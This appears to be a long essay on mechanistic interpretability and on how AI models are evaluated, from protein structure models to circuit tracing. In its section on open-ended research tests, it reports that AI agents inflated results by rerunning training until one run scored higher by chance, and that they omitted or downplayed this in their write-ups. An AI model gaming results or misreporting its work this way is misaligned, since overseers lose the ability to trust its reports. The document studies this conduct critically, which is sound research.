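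*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) describes two competing accounts of what AlphaFold 2 has learned. The first is that AlphaFold 2 combines evidence from related sequences with a learned approximation of physical energy. The second, which the paper favors, is that it recognizes patterns connecting sequences to structures in its training data.

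James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov had published evidence for the first account in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures without any related sequences, and its confidence scores separated the accurate candidates from the inaccurate ones well. Chakravarty and colleagues found, however, that the scores tended to favor the wrong structures for fold-switching proteins. *Fold-switching proteins* (2025) adds that the models miss second shapes even when the related sequences contain clear signs of them. Both sets of results could be right if AlphaFold 2 has learned a rough measure of energy that works only for structures like those it was trained on. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that newer models readily predict a protein's dominant shape but still often struggle with alternatives.

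### Absurd changes to binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed proteins in ways that should have made the correct prediction obvious. They started with the protein CDK2, whose pocket holds the molecule ATP partly because positive charges there attract ATP's negative charges. They replaced every amino acid that touches ATP, then used AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 to predict where ATP would go.

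| Replacement | Expected effect | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | Removes most of what holds ATP in place | All four models kept ATP in the pocket in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and uncharged | Fills the pocket and pushes ATP out | Two models left ATP fully inside, and the others moved it but kept it near |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | Changes the pocket's shape and chemistry | All four models kept ATP in the original pocket |

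Some predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models' training data included CDK2 bound to ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a protein and drug that were not in that data. Three of the four models again kept the drug in nearly the same place after the changes, and the fourth had misplaced it even before them.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% put the molecule in the right place in the unchanged protein, and 42% to 52% still put it there after the changes. The changes therefore moved between a third and almost half of the correctly placed molecules, so AlphaFold 3 did respond to the chemistry, but far less than it should have.

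The models also responded to changes in the molecule itself. When Masters and colleagues added chemical groups that should stop a sugar from fitting its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out, and Chai-1 moved it out at once.

Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected effects come from chemical reasoning instead of measurement. A co-folding model also has to place the molecule somewhere, even if the molecule wouldn't bind. A low confidence score could indicate that the prediction is doubtful, but confidence made little difference to how often the molecule stayed in place. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a related failure, in which mutations changed the predicted shape of the protein too little.

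The older program AutoDock Vina scores a molecule's possible positions using a formula that people can read, which approximates the physical interactions. AlphaFold 3 is more accurate, but people can't read how it reaches its predictions. When both programs are given the pocket's location, Vina places about 60% of molecules correctly and AlphaFold 3 more than 93%.

These tests matter for explanations of neural networks, which researchers often score by how well they predict activations on ordinary text. AlphaFold 3 would appear to have learned the physics if we tested it only on ordinary proteins. Evidence against this appeared only when Masters and colleagues changed the part that was supposed to be responsible for the result.

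### Reading biology out of protein models

Researchers can also study how these models work. Meta trained ESM-2, a language model for proteins, to predict hidden amino acids in millions of sequences, and it can be used to predict which positions touch in the folded protein. In 2024, Zhidian Zhang, Sergey Ovchinnikov and colleagues investigated how it does this. They changed each amino acid in turn and measured how the predictions at every other position shifted. They also hid most of a sequence and found that ESM-2 recovered contacts best when the visible parts included the short stretches around the positions involved.

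Researchers who analyzed ESM-2 concluded that it stores pairs of short patterns that tend to occur together, along with statistics about how they change together, much as simpler statistical methods do. The targeted analysis is useful because it gives a reason for the model's predictions that the predictions alone didn't reveal, though that reason concerns evolution rather than the forces that hold a protein together.

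Elana Simon and James Zou took a broader approach in the same year. They trained sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's team later lost confidence in, on ESM-2's activations. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Single neurons had at most 46 matches to 15 concepts, as we'd expect if ESM-2 uses superposition.

Simon and Zou could check these features automatically because biologists had already labeled the relevant parts of many proteins. Some features pointed to labels that were missing from the databases. A feature that matches nothing in the databases could represent unknown biology or be an accident of training, and somebody would have to do an experiment to find out which. A list of features also doesn't show how the network combines them into a prediction.

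### An enzyme search by 949 agents

In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how Anthropic used AI agents to search for new biological systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic gave the agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents worked without human input for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

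An agent made the main discovery outside its main line of search, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes, in which the DNA between repeats stores guides to particular targets. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that conventional searches miss such patterns because they sort proteins by features chosen in advance. The researchers also examined the internals of the model, Claude Mythos 5, and attributed the observation to particular internal signals that respond to repeated DNA.

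Anthropic's scientists then found that infected bacteria produce a set of short RNAs from the repeats. They had not shown that the enzyme was active, and in October nobody knew what the system did or had evidence that it edits genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says Claude's finding is essentially the same as unpublished work he had kept on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he suspects that people guided the search more than the company suggests. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

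Noticing the pattern was quick, regardless of who noticed it first. Anyone can confirm that the repeats exist by looking at the DNA, but biologists have to do experiments to find out what the repeats are for, and those may take much longer than 21 hours. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when an agent reports an unusual feature in a network but its function is unknown.

### Two tests of open-ended research

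Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

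Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, 15% remained. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. If agents wrote explanations of neural networks this way, the explanations would clearly describe parts that hardly matter.

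Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, though its output didn't mention this, and it still fell short of the original. This suggests that part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea, not just having it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. As in CASP, the answers stayed hidden until the test was over.

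The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those in the original papers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Reviews by other AI systems raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the problems. Dozens of rounds of review never produced an acceptance. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

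A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so the first setup probably didn't cause them. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the results are better evidence of which parts of research are hard for agents than of what the latest agents can do.

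### Known answers and judged answers

Agents do much better when a machine can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tests in which agents beat human experts, such as making a small language model train faster. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where people can verify results fairly quickly. However, agents can improve their scores without new ideas. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a research task with regular feedback. It found large differences between models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

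Replacing the score with human judgment would be difficult because experts often disagree about research. NeurIPS, the conference where the two papers were submitted, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent trained to please such reviewers would receive a very noisy signal and might partly learn how to sound convincing.

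Protein researchers avoided this problem when predicting shape because they had about 170,000 measured structures and a formula for scoring new predictions. They have no comparable collection of folding paths. Similarly, in symbolic regression, an equation can fit the data without being the right law.

Nobody has a large collection of trained neural networks with known complete explanations. Researchers could make one by building many small networks around algorithms they had chosen, then train an AI system to predict the algorithm from the weights. The system might become very accurate on similar networks. But it might also give its usual explanation for a familiar network after somebody had disabled the part that made the explanation true, just as AlphaFold 3 kept putting molecules into pockets that could no longer hold them. To find out, researchers would have to alter the networks and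 check whether the explanations changed too.

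## Trials of explanation methods on a microprocessor and on neural networks

Researchers can test an explanation method by using it on a system that people already understand. They can also use it on a system with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights, to see whether it finds something anyway. Several popular methods have failed one of these tests. Newer work on trained networks passes stricter tests, but it covers only small parts of the networks.

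### Neuroscience methods on a 1970s processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip and recovered a netlist of 3,510 transistors, which was accurate enough for Jonas and Kording to simulate the chip running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They recorded every transistor and analyzed the recordings as neuroscientists analyze brains. They knew that a good answer would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals, and uses those signals to make its arithmetic unit work on numbers in its registers.

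They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 stopped exactly one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails if it needs that part while starting up, so the result would probably not carry over to a fourth game. It would therefore be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they remove attention heads to see which ones a task needs.

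Neuroscientists also describe neurons by their tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting it. The transistors' activity and the pixel's brightness probably both varied with the stage of the game.

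An analysis of the wiring around three registers sorted the transistors into types. Some stored bits, some mostly inverted signals, and some controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. These patterns were real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping didn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. Another method tested whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running *Pitfall*.

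Finally, Jonas and Kording summarized the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Many of the findings were true, but together they fell far short of the explanation that engineering students learn.

### The radio essay and the replies

The study's forerunner was Yuri Lazebnik's *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), an essay about molecular biology. Lazebnik imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. He argued that this approach fails for tunable components. A radio set to the wrong frequency, for example, has no broken part to find. He wanted biologists to adopt a more quantitative language, like the one engineers use for circuits.

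Kamoun (2017) replied in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* that biologists can "hack" an organism by editing its genome, without understanding it deeply. This is a good argument for targeted analysis when the goal is to change something and the result is easy to check, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the change's other effects.

One objection to the processor study is that brains differ from processors. Neurons are analog and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording accept this, but they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and they could perform any experiment on it. Researchers can also experiment freely on neural networks, because they can record and alter everything in them.

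Jonas and Kording largely agree with another objection, that better methods exist. They used textbook methods, and the games were poor experiments because each one used many parts of the processor at once. Removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. If they had known, as chip analysts do, that processors contain adders, they could also have searched for them. The study is therefore strong evidence that complete data are not enough to explain a chip, but much weaker evidence that automatic methods can't explain one.

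### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would look like responses by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They replaced its trained weights with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from movie reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

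Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so the probe itself can learn which activations go with words like "awful". Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but the original text contains it too.

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random copies, using the formula

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

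A small p means that the result is unlikely to come from the network's structure alone. Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 20 random copies on movie reviews. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the copies. With 20 copies, p is 0.048 if no copy matches the trained network and 0.095 if one does, so a single match puts p above the usual threshold of 0.05. With more copies, the difference might have been significant for the later layers, where the trained network's lead was growing.

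Some findings held up in the comparison with random copies. BERT's middle layers did better than the copies at identifying parts of speech, and the last layers of another model, Pythia-160M, did better at locating places on a map.

Other methods share this problem with probes. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and circuit searches found circuits in random networks. This fits the earlier finding that even a tiny network can have many different circuits that pass the usual tests.

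### Networks with a planted algorithm

Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer, producing a network whose algorithm is known. The compiled weights look very different from those of trained networks, so a later collection, InterpBench, contains networks trained to carry out the same programs with more natural weights.

One of these programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given c, x, a, it should return 0, 1/2, 1/3. A layer of neurons outputs 1 for each x and 0 for every other token, which gives 0, 1, 0. An attention head then averages these values up to each position. A correct explanation has to identify both steps.

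*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 such networks to test HyVE, an AI agent. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by altering the component's activations. In the example, it could swap the activations for x and for another letter, then check whether the output changed as if the letters themselves had been swapped. Khan and colleagues told the agent which components mattered, only about two per circuit on average, so it didn't have to find the circuits itself.

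| Model running the agent | Right type of component | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right account of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |

The descriptions are the best measure here, because an agent could do fairly well on the others without understanding the network. There were only five types of component, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 44% (72 of 163). An agent can also give a correct account of the task without looking inside the network. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Its account of the task was correct as often as HyVE's, 77% of the time. But it altered activations in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the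 task from the examples without loading the network.

### Early explanations of GPT-2

The best-known hand-made explanation of a language model, published in 2022, covers only how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in one family of sentences. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others discourage attention to John, and others copy the remaining name. The circuit responsible for this behavior contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of the other heads with averages, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

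In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only a little over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Even a perfect label would describe only when a neuron is active, not how the network uses it.

### Sparse circuits

OpenAI later tried training networks to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest networks). They then searched automatically for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

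One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to end a string. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit predicts whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A nested list with two opening brackets in its first ten tokens has an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a list with one. But if the nested list runs to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02, so the network should wrongly predict a single closing bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full network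 makes this mistake, as do ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is better evidence for the explanation than matching the network's behavior on familiar inputs.

To test each circuit, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside it at its average activation and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the full network's performance on the task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match the network's real computations. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

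People also explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to explain a leading model fully this way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a more exhaustive analysis. For each weight in a sample, a language model wrote a short Python function to predict where in a text the weight matters. One weight, for instance, matters at the words `import` and `from`. To check a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function predicted it mattered. Keeping the weight in those places had to undo at least 75% of the harm done by removing it completely, and keeping it only in the other places had to undo no more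 than 25%.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Network | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
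| Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia-70M, the strictest check removed nearly all the apparent successes. The figures for the sparse networks may be too low, because the functions could refer only to nearby tokens, not meaning. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a function that passes shows when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Circuit tracing

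Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, works on ordinary models, including the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. The substitute has up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at a time. The researchers then graph how these features influence one another on a single prompt.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, some features track the approximate size of the answer. Another responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and favors answers ending in 5. Together they lead to 95. The model combines several rules of thumb instead of carrying digits as people do on paper.

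The graphs describe the substitute, which may work differently from the model. For Haiku, the substitute reproduced the original layers with a normalized error of about 22%. When the researchers altered features, the effects in the substitute and the original model were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The substitute can also hide steps. On a prompt about capitals, one version of the method showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, while the main version merged the repetitions into one step.

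Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, this doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

Explaining a model may not always require a substitute for its neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons.

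### AI agents on trained models

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six circuits that people had already explained. The agent designed its own experiments and used about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations were often close to the published ones but usually did not fully match them. The same model did about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results, so letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

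The comparison with published work was also flawed because Claude could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit from memory, though it never mentioned this during the analysis. To test whether Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply only when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. Claude therefore used the evidence, but memory may also have helped.

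The published answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore devised a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score, from −1 to 1, how well groups of supposedly similar heads fit together. Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random groups averaged −0.28 to −0.18. The agent had found some real structure, but usually less than the experts had.

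Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components, GPT-5.4's for six and Gemini 3.1 Pro's for one. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the planted algorithms, but in Llama it often treated a component as a cause of the answer merely because the component's activity correlated with the answer. This is only one circuit, and its ten components are only about 1% of Llama's attention heads and neuron layers, but the result suggests that success on planted algorithms does not reliably predict performance on real models.

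Stronger models released since then may make fewer of these mistakes. Better tools may also be needed, since Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside a model have not clearly helped such agents.

### Coverage compared with binaries and chips

Automated methods have reconstructed much more of binaries and chips than they have explained of any large neural network. AI agents and volunteers matched every function of *Snowboard Kids 2* byte for byte, and agents matched 83% of the functions in a much larger game. Analysts of the iPhone 7 chip assigned 83% of its gates to known kinds of block and worked out its main algorithm. The comparable figure for Pythia-70M, a tiny network by current standards, is 0.4% of sampled weights, and those explanations cover only when the weights matter. Researchers have found full programs only for very small networks, such as the 32 that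 MIPS solved.

These percentages measure different things. The figures for games overstate how much people understand. A single weight is a much smaller unit than a function, and a network could be explainable in terms of larger parts even if most of its weights were not explainable individually. The circuit studies do use larger parts, but they cover only a few chosen behaviors and test each circuit on a sample of inputs.

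Measuring how much remains unexplained is also harder for a network than for a game, whose unmatched functions can be counted, because nobody has a list of everything a language model can do.

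## How neural networks differ from programs and from natural systems

Like a program, a trained neural network has an exact, finite description, but nobody designed its parts, just as nobody designed a brain's. It is therefore harder to explain than a program of similar size, though much easier to experiment on than a brain. AI labor could make up for some of what researchers lack, such as the time to run and interpret millions of experiments, but there is no designer's plan for it to recover.

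### Olah's comparison, row by row

Olah matches programs with networks in five rows:

| Programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or direction of a feature |

A program's binary and a neural network's weights both determine exactly what a machine will do, and both are unreadable as they stand. But a large program usually skips much of its code on any one run, so an analyst studying that run can ignore the skipped code. An ordinary network uses every weight in every prediction, even if many have almost no effect. Some large models use only some of their weights for each token, but that can still be billions of weights.

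A network's architecture is also comparable to the processor a program runs on, and here the differences make networks easier to reverse engineer. Researchers who have a network's weights normally know its architecture too, while a reverse engineer may not know what kind of processor a binary runs on. Nanda's notes of his call with Itay Yona include the example of a router binary, where the analyst has to infer the hardware from patterns in the code. A transformer also performs the same sequence of operations for every token, so nobody has to recover a control-flow graph.

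A program's memory corresponds closely to a neural network's activations. Both change with every input, and researchers can record both at every step. Olah points out that the line `y = x + 5` means nothing until we know what x and y stand for. Similarly, we can't interpret a weight until we know what the activations at either end of it represent.

The comparison is weakest for variables and features. A binary doesn't come with a list of variables either, so a reverse engineer has to divide memory into pieces that make sense separately. Hardware makes this easier, because processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in a byte. Olah suggests that the function f, which a network applies to each neuron separately, can have a similar effect. Suppose f replaces negative numbers with zero, and two neurons have to carry the quantities a = 1 and b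 = 3. If each neuron carries one quantity, both pass through unchanged. If the neurons carry the sum and the difference instead, f damages them:

a + b = 4, which stays 4  
a − b = −2, which becomes 0

A later layer used to recover the quantities would incorrectly get (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 for a and (4 − 0) / 2 = 2 for b. Training therefore has some tendency to give each feature its own neuron, but superposition works against this. A programmer may pack several values into one byte, but each bit still belongs to one value, whereas under superposition no grouping of the neurons separates the features.

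Olah regards finding independent pieces as arguably the central task in interpretability, and as more basic than finding modules. A program written as one enormous function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory had no coherent variables would be far harder. If researchers found the right features, they could read each weight as a connection between two of them.

### Why a finite description helps

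Olah argued that weights, like code, are a finite description. He was replying to an objection based on the curse of dimensionality, which is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. A program that adds up a thousand bytes has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs, but a few lines of code describe what it does with all of them.

Other approaches mostly avoid the problem. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, or how a large network behaves near one chosen input. Olah was once keen on studying only realistic inputs, but these also vary in too many ways. For instance, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

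Olah's reply shows that an explanation doesn't have to go through the inputs one at a time. The list of weights already meets that condition but explains nothing by itself, and we still don't know whether another description would be easier to reason with. A mathematician who commented on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers might find an explanation for each of many small regions of the data but none for all of it. Some programs are like this: they consist of a long series of `if` statements, with a separate rule for each case. A few thousand such rules can together be a complete explanation, but if their number grows exponentially with the length of the input, the curse of dimensionality returns.

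### What programmers leave behind

Yona tries to think in the programmer's terms, which lets an analyst ignore the irrelevant detail the compiler adds. A network has no programmer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. We know what the training procedure rewards, such as predicting the next token, but many mechanisms could earn that reward, and we can't choose between them by asking what a sensible engineer would have done.

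Programs also have to interact with the outside world in standard ways. To find where Photoshop checks its serial number, an analyst using Yona's approach sets a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every place where it opens a message window. The analyst then enters a wrong number, sees which breakpoint stops the program, and works backward to the calling code. A language model's inputs and outputs are standard too, but everything between them is in a form that training produced. The model has no labeled "refuse the request" function where a researcher could set a breakpoint.

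Programs also rarely compensate for damage. If somebody deletes a function, the code that depends on it usually fails, and the failure is a clue to what the function did. When researchers remove a component of a language model, other components often compensate, an effect called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. If researchers remove it and another head then adds 2 more points than before, the score falls by only 1, so the test captures only a third of what the missing head normally contributes.

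Researchers can test for this by removing components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Machines could test all the pairs and perhaps all the groups of three, but not every group of every size.

Most programs keep their data separate from their code, so someone rebuilding a video game can label a file as the pictures for one level without analyzing it further. A language model stores facts and procedures in the same kind of weights. A complete explanation would have to list the facts that follow from no rule, such as the capitals of countries, but a long list can still be easy to use if it is well organized. It is harder to show that certain weights do nothing except store the list.

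### Advantages over neuroscience and biology

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, and only for a limited number of stimuli. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial neural networks, starting with the ability to record every neuron on any number of inputs. Mukherjee's reading notes on the essay, also titled *Interpretability Vs Neuroscience*, add that these recordings contain no noise. Researchers also know the strength of every connection, which even a full wiring diagram of a brain would not show.

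Researchers can also change any part of a network as precisely as they like and then restore it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will, which is more access than any natural scientist has ever had.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule used in training are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step. Biologists have no comparable access to evolution. However, developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers have less access than the developers do.

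This access makes experiments easy to run, but researchers still have to decide what to look for. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their simulated processor, but standard methods did not explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers can't see features in the weights and have to propose them to explain what they observe.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda compared training to evolution. Both make a vast number of small improvements, and neither favors results that people can understand. He therefore expects interpretability to resemble biology, which has produced much useful knowledge without fully explaining any organism.

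The same interview includes some evidence that people can learn concepts that originated in a network. Researchers found chess positions that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, extracted the concepts involved, and taught them to the grandmasters. Nanda knew of no other case of anyone extracting superhuman knowledge from a network. He also said that this one took a lot of work and that chess is probably easier than most subjects.

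### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think that neural networks' resemblance to natural systems counts against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. In a complex system, huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections, and scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

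Hendrycks and Hiscott are partly right about size. They doubt that anyone could reduce a leading model's terabytes of weights to a paragraph of under a kilobyte, and they add that if somebody could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. But a complete explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph or in one person's memory. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, an explanation a thousand times smaller than the weights would be about 330 million words long, and one person would need about 11 working years to read it. Nobody would read it all, but people and AI agents could look things up in it, as engineers do in aircraft manuals.

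Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is stronger. A network needs much of its complexity for situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones, so an explanation that leaves them out is much less useful for safety. But this objection applies to any summary, including the top-down ones they prefer.

They also observe that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that individual components reveal much less than how they are organized. But a component can have a definite role even if the system works without it. An airliner can fly with one engine off, and engineers can still explain what that engine does.

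Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, describing the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, those components no longer performed as well. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes Hendrycks and Hiscott's assessment with examples such as a 2013 method for inspecting image classifiers, which its inventors used to build a better classifier. Such examples are good evidence that the field has been useful, but the improvements came from partial insights, so they provide little evidence about whether networks can be explained completely.

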